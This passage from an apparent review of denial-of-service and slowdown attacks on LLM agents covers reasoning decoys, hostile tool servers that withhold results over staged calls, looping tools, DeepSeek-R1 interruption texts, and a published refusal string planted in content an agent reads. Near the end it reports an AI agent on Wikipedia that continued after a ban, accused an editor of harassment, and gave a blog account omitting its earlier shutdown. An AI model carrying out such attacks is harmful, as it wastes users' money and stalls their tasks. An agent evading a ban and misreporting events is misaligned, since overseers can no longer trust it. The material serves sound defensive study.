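| GPT-3.5-Turbo, email | 17 s | 182 s | 5.3 times | 80% | 93%, 93% |
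| GPT-3.5-Turbo, computer | 20 s | 200 s | 5.7 times | 73% | 91%, 91% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, shopping | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7 times | 92% | 95%, 96.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, email | 30 s | 335 s | 9.9 times | 91% | 95%, 96.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, computer | 38 s | 360 s | 10.8 times | 86% | 95%, 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, shopping | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1 times | 90% | 96%, 96.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, email | 28 s | 320 s | 9.3 times | 89% | 96%, 96.2% |
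| GPT-OSS-120B, computer | 34 s | 345 s | 10.0 times | 84% | 95.8%, 96.0% |

Li and colleagues estimate overall success by multiplying the rate at which triggers worked by the rate at which agents took up the content. If the two rates are independent, this gives 87% for the shopping agent with LLaMA and 48% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy didn't visibly drop, but each setting had only 50 tasks. The confidence interval around the 96.1% runs from 88% to 99.5%, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

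The request for lengthy reasoning seems to strengthen the attack, but less than the decoy itself does. The LLaMA shopping agent produced 7.6 times its normal reasoning tokens with tailored and refined decoys of the kind Kumar and colleagues used, compared with 9.7 times under the full attack. The agent took up the decoys about equally often in both cases.

The token counts include only the reasoning visible in the agent's record, so they omit hidden reasoning and the tokens used to resend a longer history. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, visible tokens rose about fivefold, while the time taken rose nine- to elevenfold. Time is probably the better measure of what a user would notice.

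### Why the answer has to stay correct

The attacker in this study wants the agent to keep consuming resources. If the agent takes a wrong action, the harness may end the run, the model may refuse to continue, or a cheaper model may take over. Any of these safeguards stops the waste, so Li and colleagues count an early failure as a success for the defence. Requiring a correct result also lets them distinguish slowing an agent down from hijacking it.

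A user whose vacuum cleaner comparison ends early, without a recommendation, may see it differently. The choice of what to count also affects the results of defence tests. A monitor that stopped every run whose reasoning grew unusually long would prevent this attack completely, but anyone who could plant a decoy could then trigger the monitor to make tasks fail.

### What the attacker has to invest

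The best results depend on access to the model's internals, which an attacker has only for models whose developers publish them, though many people run agents on such models. The larger obstacle is that triggers work poorly on tasks other than the one they were developed for. When Li and colleagues reused a trigger on other shopping tasks with the LLaMA shopping agent, the attack's overall success rate fell from 87% to 31%. When they used the LLaMA attack unchanged on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21% of attempts succeeded, although the successful ones still increased reasoning 4.8 times.

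Finding a trigger for GPT-3.5-Turbo cost about $10. Optimising the attacker's page took another 900 runs of the agent, and the page being tested slowed many of them. An attacker who only wants to waste other people's money would so have to slow hundreds of runs before the victims lost as much as the attacker had spent. That expense may not matter to someone who wants to delay a particular agent at a particular moment.

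The general decoys of Kumar and colleagues take less work because one text can go on many pages, and they transfer better between models. A decoy refined on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than one refined on DeepSeek-R1 itself. A decoy refined on DeepSeek-R1 increased o1's reasoning 11.4-fold, but one refined on o1-mini increased it only 2.9-fold.

### Problems with no solution

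Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, found another way to prolong reasoning without access to a model's internals. They split mathematics problems into premises and a question, then deleted premises or swapped parts between problems until the pieces no longer fitted together. A genetic search, using only about 60 queries per model, kept the versions that produced the longest responses and the most words of hesitation.

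The headline 26.1-fold increase in response length compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response to the altered problems with its longest response to the originals, on one collection of competition problems. The average increase on that collection was nearly 25-fold. Increases in other tests were often much smaller, such as about 4-fold for OpenAI's o3 on the same collection and 1.3-fold for Gemini 2.5 Flash on simpler problems.

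This is compatible with the idea that models reason longest when they can check their work. A model can check each calculation in a broken problem and still never find an answer that satisfies all the premises, so it has a reason to go back but no answer to stop at. The attack has a narrower use than a decoy because the attacker writes the question, no agent is involved, and there is no correct answer to preserve. *CODE* (2026) applies a related idea in a setting closer to that of agents, by planting contradictions in documents that a model retrieves.

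### Signs that slow a robot

Some robots use a model that reads camera images and writes out its reasoning before choosing an action. An attacker can feed text to such a model by placing a printed sign in the camera's view. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) searched for short texts that combine several demands, such as resolving a moral conflict and explaining the decision in a set format. These demands have little to do with the road, and in one example the model repeatedly restarted its reasoning after writing that the sign didn't match the scene.

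The researchers added the four best texts to 3,000 road images and tested three openly available models. On average, each text slowed each model, by a factor of 1.15 to 3.11 on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL and up to 6.96 on Gemma3, the model they had used for the search. In a smaller comparison, random text of similar length had almost no effect. They also printed a sign and placed it about two metres from a camera on a stationary vehicle in an office. The sign slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.74 and the other two by a factor of about two.

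In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to decide when the image contained random text and 47.7 seconds when it contained optimised text. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds, so a model this slow could not handle emergency braking even without an attack. A delivery robot that can wait at a kerb is a more plausible target, and the harm would be lost time. Han and colleagues counted any sufficiently large slowdown as a success, whether or not the decision changed, so their results don't show that the robot would still act correctly. They also didn't test a moving robot, which would see the sign from changing distances and angles.

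A robot that acts without waiting for its written reasoning could avoid much of the delay. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that learns from written reasoning but works this way. It matched the performance of a version that waits, with up to 3.4 times lower latency. A sign that only lengthens the reasoning text should do less harm to such a robot, unless the robot also uses the text as its memory of earlier steps.

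### Results on newer models

Kumar and colleagues found that decoys still worked on several models from 2026, and they conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. With a decoy in its context, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, produced about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But this comparison only includes token counts with a decoy, so Fable 5 may reason longer with or without one. The data for OpenAI's models do support the conclusion, because o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used 560 tokens on these questions, but with a decoy o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610.

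They also put decoys into the files that coding agents read. All the agents' programs still passed their tests. The strongest effect came from skill files:

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, normal and attacked | Other output tokens, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186, 795 | 2,657, 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225, 622 | 2,495, 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722, 9,175 | 182, 389 |

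OpenCode's reasoning rose 12.7 times, the highest figure in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust because its reasoning rose only 2.8 times. But coding agents can write a program to solve the decoy, and that program counts as ordinary output rather than reasoning. Claude Code's total tokens rose about fourfold, slightly more than Codex's.

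Some other attempts have failed. Han and colleagues showed four OverThink decoys to their vision models as text in an image. Response times on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL stayed between 0.95 and 1.12 times normal, while Gemma3 slowed by 2.4 to 3.8 times. Kumar and colleagues found that a rival attack, ReasoningBomb, raised o1's reasoning by only about a tenth in their setting. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), ReasoningBomb's creators had reported six to seven times as many tokens as for ordinary queries. How well a decoy works evidently depends a good deal on how the model encounters it.

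Developers also have their own reasons to shorten reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) discouraged compressed models from using 50 words that signal hesitation, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Reasoning became 12% to 23% shorter without loss of accuracy. Training models to reason efficiently could shorten it further, but would not necessarily reduce the ratio of decoy to normal reasoning length that these studies report. If a model learns to answer easy questions briefly but still works through every decoy, the ratio rises. Something like this happened when Kumar and colleagues set o1 to low reasoning effort. A decoy drew half as many tokens as at high effort, but the increase over normal was 14.3 times, compared with 12.6 times at high effort.

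### When longer reasoning becomes an outage

Kumar and colleagues give a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, so 3,900 reasoning tokens cost about 20 cents. A company that offers an assistant for a flat fee would notice this cost only if many users' agents read the planted page, but even a single user would immediately notice a purchase taking five minutes instead of the usual 30 seconds.

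Whether a service becomes unavailable depends on the number of extra tokens but also, according to Gu and colleagues, on the system's spare capacity, any limits already in place, whether requests share a queue, and what happens when an answer arrives late. They cite one study of model servers in which longer output alone did less harm than attacks aimed directly at the scheduler and memory. A decoy that adds a minute to a nightly report may have no practical effect, but the same delay could make an agent miss a deadline or, if the server is already near its limit, hold up other users.

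## Tool servers that stretch a task into many calls

A decoy lengthens a single response, and providers cap response length. A hostile tool server gets around this cap by making the agent call it repeatedly, because the cap applies to each response separately.

### What a tool server controls

A tool server's descriptions typically sit alongside the developer's instructions in the model's context, according to *MCP-ITP* (2026). The server also writes everything the tool returns. If the agent comparing vacuum cleaners uses a server to look up prices, the server controls what counts as a valid request and when it returns the price.

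Agents have to act on a server's messages to use almost any tool. An honest server may reply that a search is still running, that more results are on page two, or that a date is in the wrong format. A hostile server can send the same kinds of message without cause, and the agent usually can't check whether a lookup needs another step. MCP also has a feature called sampling that lets a server request a response from the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the server can give its messages the user's role in these requests.

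### A result withheld until the last call

In January 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned honest tool servers into hostile ones by changing only the text that the model sees and the rules for when the server replies with what. A price lookup would then go like this:

1. The tool description asks for two extra inputs, a stage number and a long list of filler that the model has to write out in full.
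2. If the list is complete, the server replies that the lookup is in progress and asks for the next stage.
3. If the model has shortened the list, the server reports an error and asks for the same stage again.
4. After the last stage, the server returns the price that the honest version would have returned at once.

A language model revised the server's texts one small edit at a time, and a tree search selected which version to develop further. The search first looked for texts that made agents go through the stages in order, then for texts that produced longer lists.

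The researchers tested six models on 464 single-tool requests from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. The table shows average output tokens per request. The last column gives the share of tasks solved without an attack, then the share of attacked runs in which the attack worked and the agent also solved the task.

| Model and benchmark | Normal | Attacked | Increase | Solved normally, attacked and solved |
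|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1%, 96.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 times | 94.6%, 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, ToolBench | 634 | 63,694 | 100 times | 95.0%, 83.1% |
| Mistral Large, ToolBench | 127 | 61,354 | 483 times | 90.8%, 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B, ToolBench | 197 | 65,546 | 333 times | 86.6%, 78.9% |
| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 65.5 times | 90.4%, 84.3% |
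| Llama 3.3 70B, BFCL | 195 | 77,052 | 395 times | 100%, 93.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, BFCL | 770 | 67,585 | 88 times | 98.5%, 82.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, BFCL | 389 | 67,656 | 174 times | 88.8%, 83.3% |
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 83.8%, 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 times | 95.4%, 76.3% |
| Seed 32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 times | 98.0%, 92.4% |

Llama on ToolBench is the best case, with 96.2% against 98.1% normally. The average gap is nine percentage points and the largest is 19. Some of that gap may come from runs in which the agent refused to write the list but still solved the task, so the loss of correct answers could be smaller than the gap.

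The attack seems to have used about six tool calls per request, since the researchers gave a rival attack six calls to match it. At that rate, each call would have carried roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, close to the limit of 16,384 per response. A cap of 15 steps would not have interrupted these runs.

The search mostly made the attack more reliable. A version written by hand already produced 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, but it succeeded only 50% to 64% of the time on every model except Llama.

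The attack also slowed work for other users of the same machines. During the attack, the server's memory for conversations in progress went from less than 1% full to between 35% and 74%, and an unrelated job running alongside processed about half as many tokens per second as before. This matters to organisations that run their own models, but a customer of a large provider would mainly notice the higher bill and the delay.

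Filters for unusual text let the server's messages through. Models that checked the full record of each run for safety flagged fewer than 3% of attacked runs, probably because nothing in them looked dangerous. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped the resources used, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

### What an increase of 658 times costs

*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) reports costs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that fit a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, Mistral Large's 87 tokens would cost about a tenth of a cent, and its 57,255 tokens would cost 86 cents. For Seed on ToolBench, where the increase was only 65.5 times, the cost would rise from 2 cents to $1.28.

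The case with the smallest multiple therefore adds more to the bill than the case with the largest. Mistral Large wrote fewer tokens under attack on BFCL than any other model in the table. Its multiple is so high because its normal replies were only a few dozen words long.

Counting only output also understates the baseline cost, because a real agent reads long instructions and many tool descriptions before it acts. In Dong and Lu's tests, a normal request to Claude used 60,593 input tokens and cost 19 cents. Adding 86 cents of filler would make that request about 5.6 times as expensive, not counting the cost of rereading the filler.

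### Paying again for the history

Suppose an agent makes $n$ tool calls, and each one adds $k$ tokens to the history. After the first call the model reads $k$ added tokens, after the second $2k$, and so on, up to $nk$ when it writes its answer. The total is

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If the model writes 10,000 tokens in each of 6 calls, it rereads 210,000 tokens of history, which costs 63 cents. Writing the 60,000 tokens costs 90 cents. With 20 calls, writing costs $3.00 and rereading costs $6.30. At these prices, the total cost of rereading exceeds that of writing from the tenth call on.

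Caching lowers this bill because many providers discount recently processed text if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. The model reads each addition at full price once and at the reduced price after that, which comes to $kn$ tokens at full price and $k\,n(n-1)/2$ at the reduced price. With a 90% discount, the history in the 20-call run costs $1.17 instead of $6.30. This cost still grows with the square of the number of calls, but it doesn't exceed the cost of writing until there are more than 80 calls.

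In Dong and Lu's strongest attack on Claude, 95% of the input tokens came from the cache. They put the cost of the attacked request at $1.01, against 19 cents for a normal one, but they ignored the discount for cached tokens and call their costs upper bounds. With a 90% discount, the attacked request would cost about 21 cents and the normal one about 5 cents.

### Padding in the results of a trusted tool

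An attacker can also exploit rereading without making the model write anything long. In *Persistent Billable State* (September 2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over a service the agent already uses. The attacker changes only what the service returns. The tool's name and description stay the same, so checking them at installation wouldn't help.

Their smallest experiment shows the effect most clearly. An agent had to retrieve a three-page document, and the researchers added about 400 tokens of padding ($k$) to each result. The next three model calls had 404, 812 and 1,214 more input tokens than in a normal run, almost exactly $k$, $2k$ and $3k$. Padding only the first result added about 400 tokens to every later call. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, and the extra tokens disappeared when the harness removed the padding before the next call.

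The main experiment used six attacks, most of which combined padding with a reason to call again:

- The service returns a similar amount of padding each time.
- It varies the format and amount.
- Several tools on the same server refer the agent to one another.
- The results start small and grow later.
- The result asks for long written analyses.
- The results grow on a schedule, and each reports that confidence is still slightly too low and asks for the next page.

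Across 243 attacked and normal runs, the highest total input was 14,293 times the input of the session's first call. This ratio overstates the harm, because any agent that rereads its history scores high on it. Normal sessions had median ratios between 24 and 55 on five of the six model families. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 and the median one cost 72 cents, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a normal session on a different task.

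These costs don't include the effect of caching. In a separate test that included caching but used workflows of only four turns, the simplest attack cost 25% more than normal with one provider and 31% more with another. The attack that starts small cost the same as normal or slightly less.

The attack's effect depended heavily on how long the agent kept going. Llama 3.3 ended all nine runs of the simplest attack within two turns. When the padding started small, the model continued for longer, and the average ratio of total input to first input was 17 times as high.

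Agents often need old results, which limits the obvious remedy of deleting them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed only 2 of 12 with each of two providers when old results were deleted. They completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when the old results were replaced with short summaries, which fixed rules produced without another model call. In tests where the results contained bulk that could be removed, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising it, even with cache discounts.

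Zhang, Xia and colleagues also built a defence that, before each new model call, checks the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the money spent. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks they tested it on. Because recorded attacks can't adapt, they also constructed runs meant to stay under individual limits. The most expensive of these cost 10.5 cents before a limit stopped it.

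The growth check wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal runs. A fixed limit on consecutive tool calls, however, interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Applying that limit only when the history was also growing quickly avoided all 60 interruptions and still stopped the recorded attacks.

Few public tool servers have such protections. The researchers read the code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found at least one of the four kinds of safeguard in 17. Only one repository limited cost. But the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit told the researchers that the harness should limit what returns to the context, so the audit is weak evidence of how many agents have protection.

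### Tools that send the agent in circles

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (February 2026), Lee, Jang and colleagues added 14 tools to an agent's normal set. Their attack needed neither a search nor a withheld result. Some of the tools prompt the agent to repeat text, and others give it side tasks such as listing edge cases. Five form a chain of analysing, validating, refining, verifying and finalising, and the last sends the agent back to the first. Any one of these calls could pass for an ordinary quality check.

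The larger effect of the two settings came when the researchers added the tools to the 44 that the coding agent Qwen-Code already had and gave the agent seven programming problems.

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens with the added tools | Increase | Time, normal and with the added tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 times | 176 s, 449 s |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 times | 82 s, 2,260 s |
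| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 times | 77 s, 727 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 times | 222 s, 1,580 s |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 times | 89 s, 925 s |

These totals include input tokens, unlike Zhou and colleagues' figures, so they count the history that the model rereads. At $3 per million tokens and without a cache discount, GLM-4.6's 33.8 million tokens would cost about $101. That is more than a hundred times the cost of the attacked run behind the 658-fold increase, although the relative increase here is much smaller. The harness allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, and some runs used up their budget without producing any output.

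The second setting was a simpler agent with 100 randomly chosen normal tools, and its token use rose by at most 14.6 times. On difficult science questions, five of six models kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 70% to 27%. On programming tasks, three models that normally solved 30% to 41% of the tasks solved less than 10%. The circular tools are therefore less reliable for raising token use unnoticed than a server that eventually returns the right result, but they can also make a task fail.

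When Lee and colleagues also blocked words that signal hesitation, token use still rose by as much as 15 times. Blocking those words shortens the reasoning within a step but doesn't stop these tools from adding steps.

### A status check that never finishes

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack by a customer. Many companies sell business software with a built-in agent for a flat subscription, so the seller pays for every extra call. Suppose a customer submits a tool that truthfully reports the status of the staff directory, then later asks the agent to create a chat channel and confirm that the directory has finished synchronising. If new updates keep arriving, the agent creates the channel and then keeps checking the status until it reaches its limit.

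With Qwen3.8-27B, the number of tool calls rose from 5 to 40 under a 40-turn limit and from 5 to 200 under a 200-turn limit, so the size of the increase mostly reflects the limit. The agent never used the status tool when the request lacked the added sentence. It made 7 calls when the request included the sentence but the status tool was absent.

The tool works as described, and a customer may have good reason to want confirmation, so reviewing the tool and the request separately misses the problem. Five scanners flagged none of 22 tools built for this attack, and the most sensitive of four research detectors flagged six.

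On five collections of business tasks, the four models made a geometric mean of 10.3 times as many calls. Qwen made 19.3 times as many and Claude Sonnet 5 made 4.1 times as many. The largest increase in requests was 93.88-fold, for Sonnet on a collection of everyday app tasks. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and, in several cases, reported the most extreme run, so these results show what is possible rather than typical.

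The increase in calls also overstates the increase in cost. In a comparison on two tasks, total tokens rose by a median of 8.7 times, but by only 1.62 times when reread text was counted once. With an efficient cache, the increase in the bill would probably be much closer to the lower figure.

Yu and colleagues simulated the pending updates. When the simulated updates stopped after ten, the agent finished normally after 37 calls. When the tool required only that the updates present at the first check had finished, the agent needed 22 calls. Making the agent wait between checks would presumably reduce the number of calls further.

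### What an attacker needs in practice

| Study | What the attacker controls | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The descriptions and replies of a tool server | The user connects the server, and the agent calls the tool |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | The results of a service already in use, plus tool descriptions in one of six attacks | The agent calls the service, and the harness keeps the results |
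| Lee and colleagues | The descriptions and replies of several tools | The user adds the tools, and the agent starts using them |
| Yu and colleagues | A status tool and the request itself | The provider accepts the tool, and updates keep arriving |
| Dong and Lu | A skill file and the script that comes with it | The user installs the skill, and the agent uses it |

All of these attacks require more than planting text in a web page. An attacker could realistically get a hostile server installed, since Lee and colleagues point to a malicious MCP package that appeared on npm, a public software library. But that attacker could often steal data instead. Running up a bill makes more sense for an attacker who wants to hurt a particular company, or for a tool provider that charges per call.

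Zhou and colleagues tested their attack in a simulator where tools returned placeholder results and each task needed a single tool. Dong and Lu tried nearly the same attack in a working installation of OpenClaw, a personal agent that can also run code. The models often wrote a short script to generate the filler instead of writing it out, so output stayed between 567 and 5,333 tokens, far below the tens of thousands in the simulator. Input still rose by 2.7 to 16.4 times, because the agents had to go through the stages and reread the history. Under the strongest version of the attack, the cost of a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2 cents to 29 cents, and Claude failed to return the expected result.

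A few cents or even a dollar per request matters little to one user, but it adds up when an agent runs unattended. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) confirmed 63 reports of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026. Khan collected failures that users and developers had reported publicly and did not look for attacks. The collection can't show how common such overruns are, but it does show that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

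## Triggers that end the model's output before the task is done

The attacks described so far give a model more to read, reason about or do. An attacker can also use text to cut off the model's output, even if the text gives the model no reason to stop. In 2025, researchers found that certain long passages of arithmetic made DeepSeek-R1 return an empty answer. In 2026, someone cut off a working agent's output with a string that Anthropic had published for developers to test their software.

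### An empty answer from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, writes its reasoning, then a special marker, then its answer. DeepSeek's software returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, and many applications use only the answer.

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, found the flaw by accident while testing whether reasoning models would accept a wrong result at the end of otherwise correct reasoning. They had R1 solve math word problems, changed digits in the results, and gave the reasoning back to the model along with the question. On some questions, R1 worked through the problem again and then stopped, leaving the answer field empty. R1 also stopped when prompted with its own unaltered reasoning, so the changed digits were unnecessary. The paper calls this "thinking stopped" and describes its probability on the chosen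 problems as extremely high, but gives no rate.

In April 2025, Cui, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, gave the deliberate use of this flaw the name reasoning interruption attack. They collected attack texts automatically:

1. A program makes up a calculation with random numbers, and R1 solves it.
2. The program sends R1's reasoning back to R1 as a new prompt.
3. If the answer field comes back empty, the program keeps the text. Otherwise it tries another calculation.

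It took 125 calculations to collect 100 working texts, a success rate of 80%. *Process or Result?* had reported that plain arithmetic rarely triggered the flaw.

| Operation | Calculations tried to collect 25 working texts | Average length of a text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 33 | 2,810 |
| Subtraction | 37 | 2,625 |
| Multiplication | 25 | 5,648 |
| Division | 30 | 6,938 |

Texts this long are expensive to test and easy to notice, so the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, shorten them to about 60% of their original length on average. They tried each shortened text three times. The subtraction texts produced an empty answer in 49 of 75 attempts (65.33%), a higher rate than before shortening, which the researchers could not explain. Shortening made the multiplication and division texts less effective, and the multiplication texts worked in only a third of attempts.

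These rates probably overstate the danger to an application. The researchers sent R1 the attack text alone because they expected a user's short request to make little difference next to thousands of tokens of arithmetic. A month later, Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, shortened one attack text to 723 tokens. It reliably triggered the flaw by itself but failed when an ordinary request came before it, and someone who plants text in a web page can't choose what else is in the context.

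### Why the answer was missing

Cui and colleagues first suspected that the marker appeared too early. They thought that R1 ended its reasoning immediately and wrote its answer, but that the software recorded this answer as reasoning and left the answer field empty.

Cui and Zuo showed that the marker was missing, not early. They had three pieces of evidence:

- When they made R1 write the marker early, the reasoning field ended at that point and the rest of the reasoning appeared in the answer field. In a run affected by the flaw, the reasoning is complete and the answer field is empty.
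- Limiting the length of the answer hardly changed the amount of text in the reasoning field, so that text was not a misplaced answer.
- When they took the reasoning from a stopped run and asked R1 to continue it, R1 wrote nothing. When they added the marker by hand, it wrote a coherent answer.

The last experiment is the most convincing because it changes only one thing and restores the answer. It also suggests that software could fix the problem by adding the marker whenever it receives complete reasoning without an answer, then letting the model continue. Cui and colleagues had already found a simpler fix. R1 generally answered normally when they made its output begin with a single space.

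Neither paper explains why R1 leaves out the marker after reading its own earlier reasoning. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured may be involved. R1 might treat the pasted reasoning as work it has already done, but this is a guess.

### A shorter attack that fills the answer field

Cui and Zuo also used the early marker in an attack. They planted a text of only 109 tokens that got R1 to write the marker almost immediately and gave it a vague, difficult problem about cryptography. R1's reasoning about the problem then went into the answer field and could fill it to its length limit before R1 answered the user's question. In the attacks of Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, the reasoning about the decoy problem does not replace the answer.

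The researchers added this text to 50 questions from each of three collections, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and algebra. They tested DeepSeek's own service and a copy of R1 on Volcano Engine, a cloud platform. Under ideal conditions, 96.33% of answers on average lacked the correct result. This figure includes R1's ordinary mistakes, so the attack caused somewhat fewer failures than 96.33% would suggest.

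The attack works best when the application sets a low limit on answer length. With a high limit, R1 may finish the decoy and still have room for the real answer, although the stray reasoning sometimes filled even a 5,000-token answer. The attacker also has to know which service hosts the model, because Volcano Engine's copy responded to a different marker than DeepSeek's.

Unlike the long passages of arithmetic, this shorter text depends on R1 following the instructions in it. That makes it closer to an ordinary prompt injection, and training a model to ignore instructions in outside material could make the text less effective.

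### What an empty answer would do to an agent

These experiments used single questions, not agents with tools. The effect on an agent would depend on how its harness handles an empty reply. If the harness stops when the model replies without a tool call, an empty reply could end the vacuum cleaner comparison with nothing delivered. The NVIDIA sample assistant that Hou and colleagues examined would instead keep asking for a reply, which could become an endless loop.

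A few retries would help against an attack that works only some of the time. If each attempt had an independent 65.33% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail about 28% of the time. But some texts probably work much more reliably than others, and retries would help less against the more reliable ones.

### Do other models have the same flaw?

None of the three papers tested a DeepSeek model released after R1, so they don't show whether later versions share the flaw. *Process or Result?* covered four other models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, and ByteDance's Doubao) but reported the empty answers only for R1. This is weak evidence that the other models are immune, because they were given reasoning that R1 had written, whereas R1 stopped after being given its own. A fair test would give each model its own reasoning, which is difficult when the provider hides it.

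The boundary between reasoning and answer is unreliable in some other models, too. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that save tokens by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker before a model has finished reasoning. The models often kept reasoning in the answer and later wrote a second marker. Alibaba's QwQ-32B did this in 34% of cases with one method and 23% with the other, averaged over five question sets. The rates were 16% and 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, and below 3% for the other two models.

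Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. Models therefore seem to learn to follow the marker, but don't always do so. However, their models wrote too much after the marker, whereas R1 omitted it and then wrote nothing. The study makes it more plausible that other models have faults at this boundary, but Koh and colleagues didn't test for R1's flaw.

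R1 may also stop early without an attack. Cui and colleagues cite an evaluation in which R1 had to find facts in very long texts and sometimes became incoherent and stopped before it finished reasoning. This could matter more for agents than the arithmetic texts do, because long tasks fill the context even without an attacker.

### A test string that worked as an off switch

Claude's equivalent weakness came from a safety feature. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check text for policy violations, which can interrupt Claude's reply and may cut it off mid-sentence. The application receives a code with "refusal" as the stop reason, but Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns that no message for the user comes with it, so developers have to detect the code and write one themselves.

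Developers need a way to trigger refusals on demand, preferably without writing anything forbidden, to test how their software handles them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* provided a fixed string that was supposed to produce a refusal when included in any prompt.

This was harmless while developers controlled everything in the prompt. But an agent's prompt also contains text from strangers, and the check evidently did not depend on who had supplied the string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists several places where an attacker could put the string, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and chats with several users. In the vacuum cleaner comparison, someone could have stopped the agent by pasting the string into a product review on a page it opened.

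The string also stayed in the saved history after a refusal, so the model received it again with the next request and could refuse even an unrelated question. Anthropic warned developers that refusals would continue if they didn't reset the conversation. Retrying might rescue a run on R1, but it would not help here until somebody removed the string.

According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, developers using the company's agent toolkit once had to search the stream of partial messages to find a refusal. A harness could easily miss one. The toolkit now reports the stop reason with the final result.

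### The agent on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, a Claude-based agent called Tom was writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting under the account TomWikiAssist. On 6 March, volunteers flagged one of the articles as AI-generated. Wikipedia prohibits articles that a language model has written from scratch, and Tom had no approval to run as a bot. An editor posted the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch".

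Tom's blog describes the consequences in *The Refusal String Attack* (2026). The agent fetched its talk page on a schedule, and every session that fetched it failed. There was no error message, so the failures looked the same as a timeout or a programming bug. The first clue was usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent itself was doing something wrong.

Removing Wikipedia from the agent's goals did not solve the problem, probably because earlier runs had left the string in its saved context. By the blog's account, it took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then cleared the saved context and changed the software to replace the string before it reached the model.

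Much of the press coverage of this incident relied on the agent's blog, which is a poor sole source for such an event. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported the ban and quoted the agent's posts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* and Malwarebytes also described the attempt to stop the agent with the string, but based much of their accounts on the blog.

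The best separate account is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, by a human writer who follows Wikipedia. It reports that the agent stopped responding after an editor used the string. Another editor blocked the account, but the agent could still write on its own talk page. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked it asked there about its purpose, and the agent replied the next day. When an editor posted the string again, the agent kept responding, complained about "targeted interference" and accused the editor of harassment. That editor then searched the public change history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between the two attempts.

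The string probably caused the first silence, since it lost its effect after a change to the code. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the block could explain some of the silence and a few editors suspected that Tom was a person pretending to be a bot. The Wikipedian tried to reach the person it believed to be the operator but had received no reply when it published, so the claims about twelve hours of debugging and the string in the saved context rest on the agent's account.

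The agent's accounts also differ in what they include. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) states that an editor posted the string twice and that it "doesn't affect my responses". The string apparently had no effect by then, but the post omits the earlier shutdown. Someone who read only this post would conclude that the string had never worked.

### Websites, malware and audits

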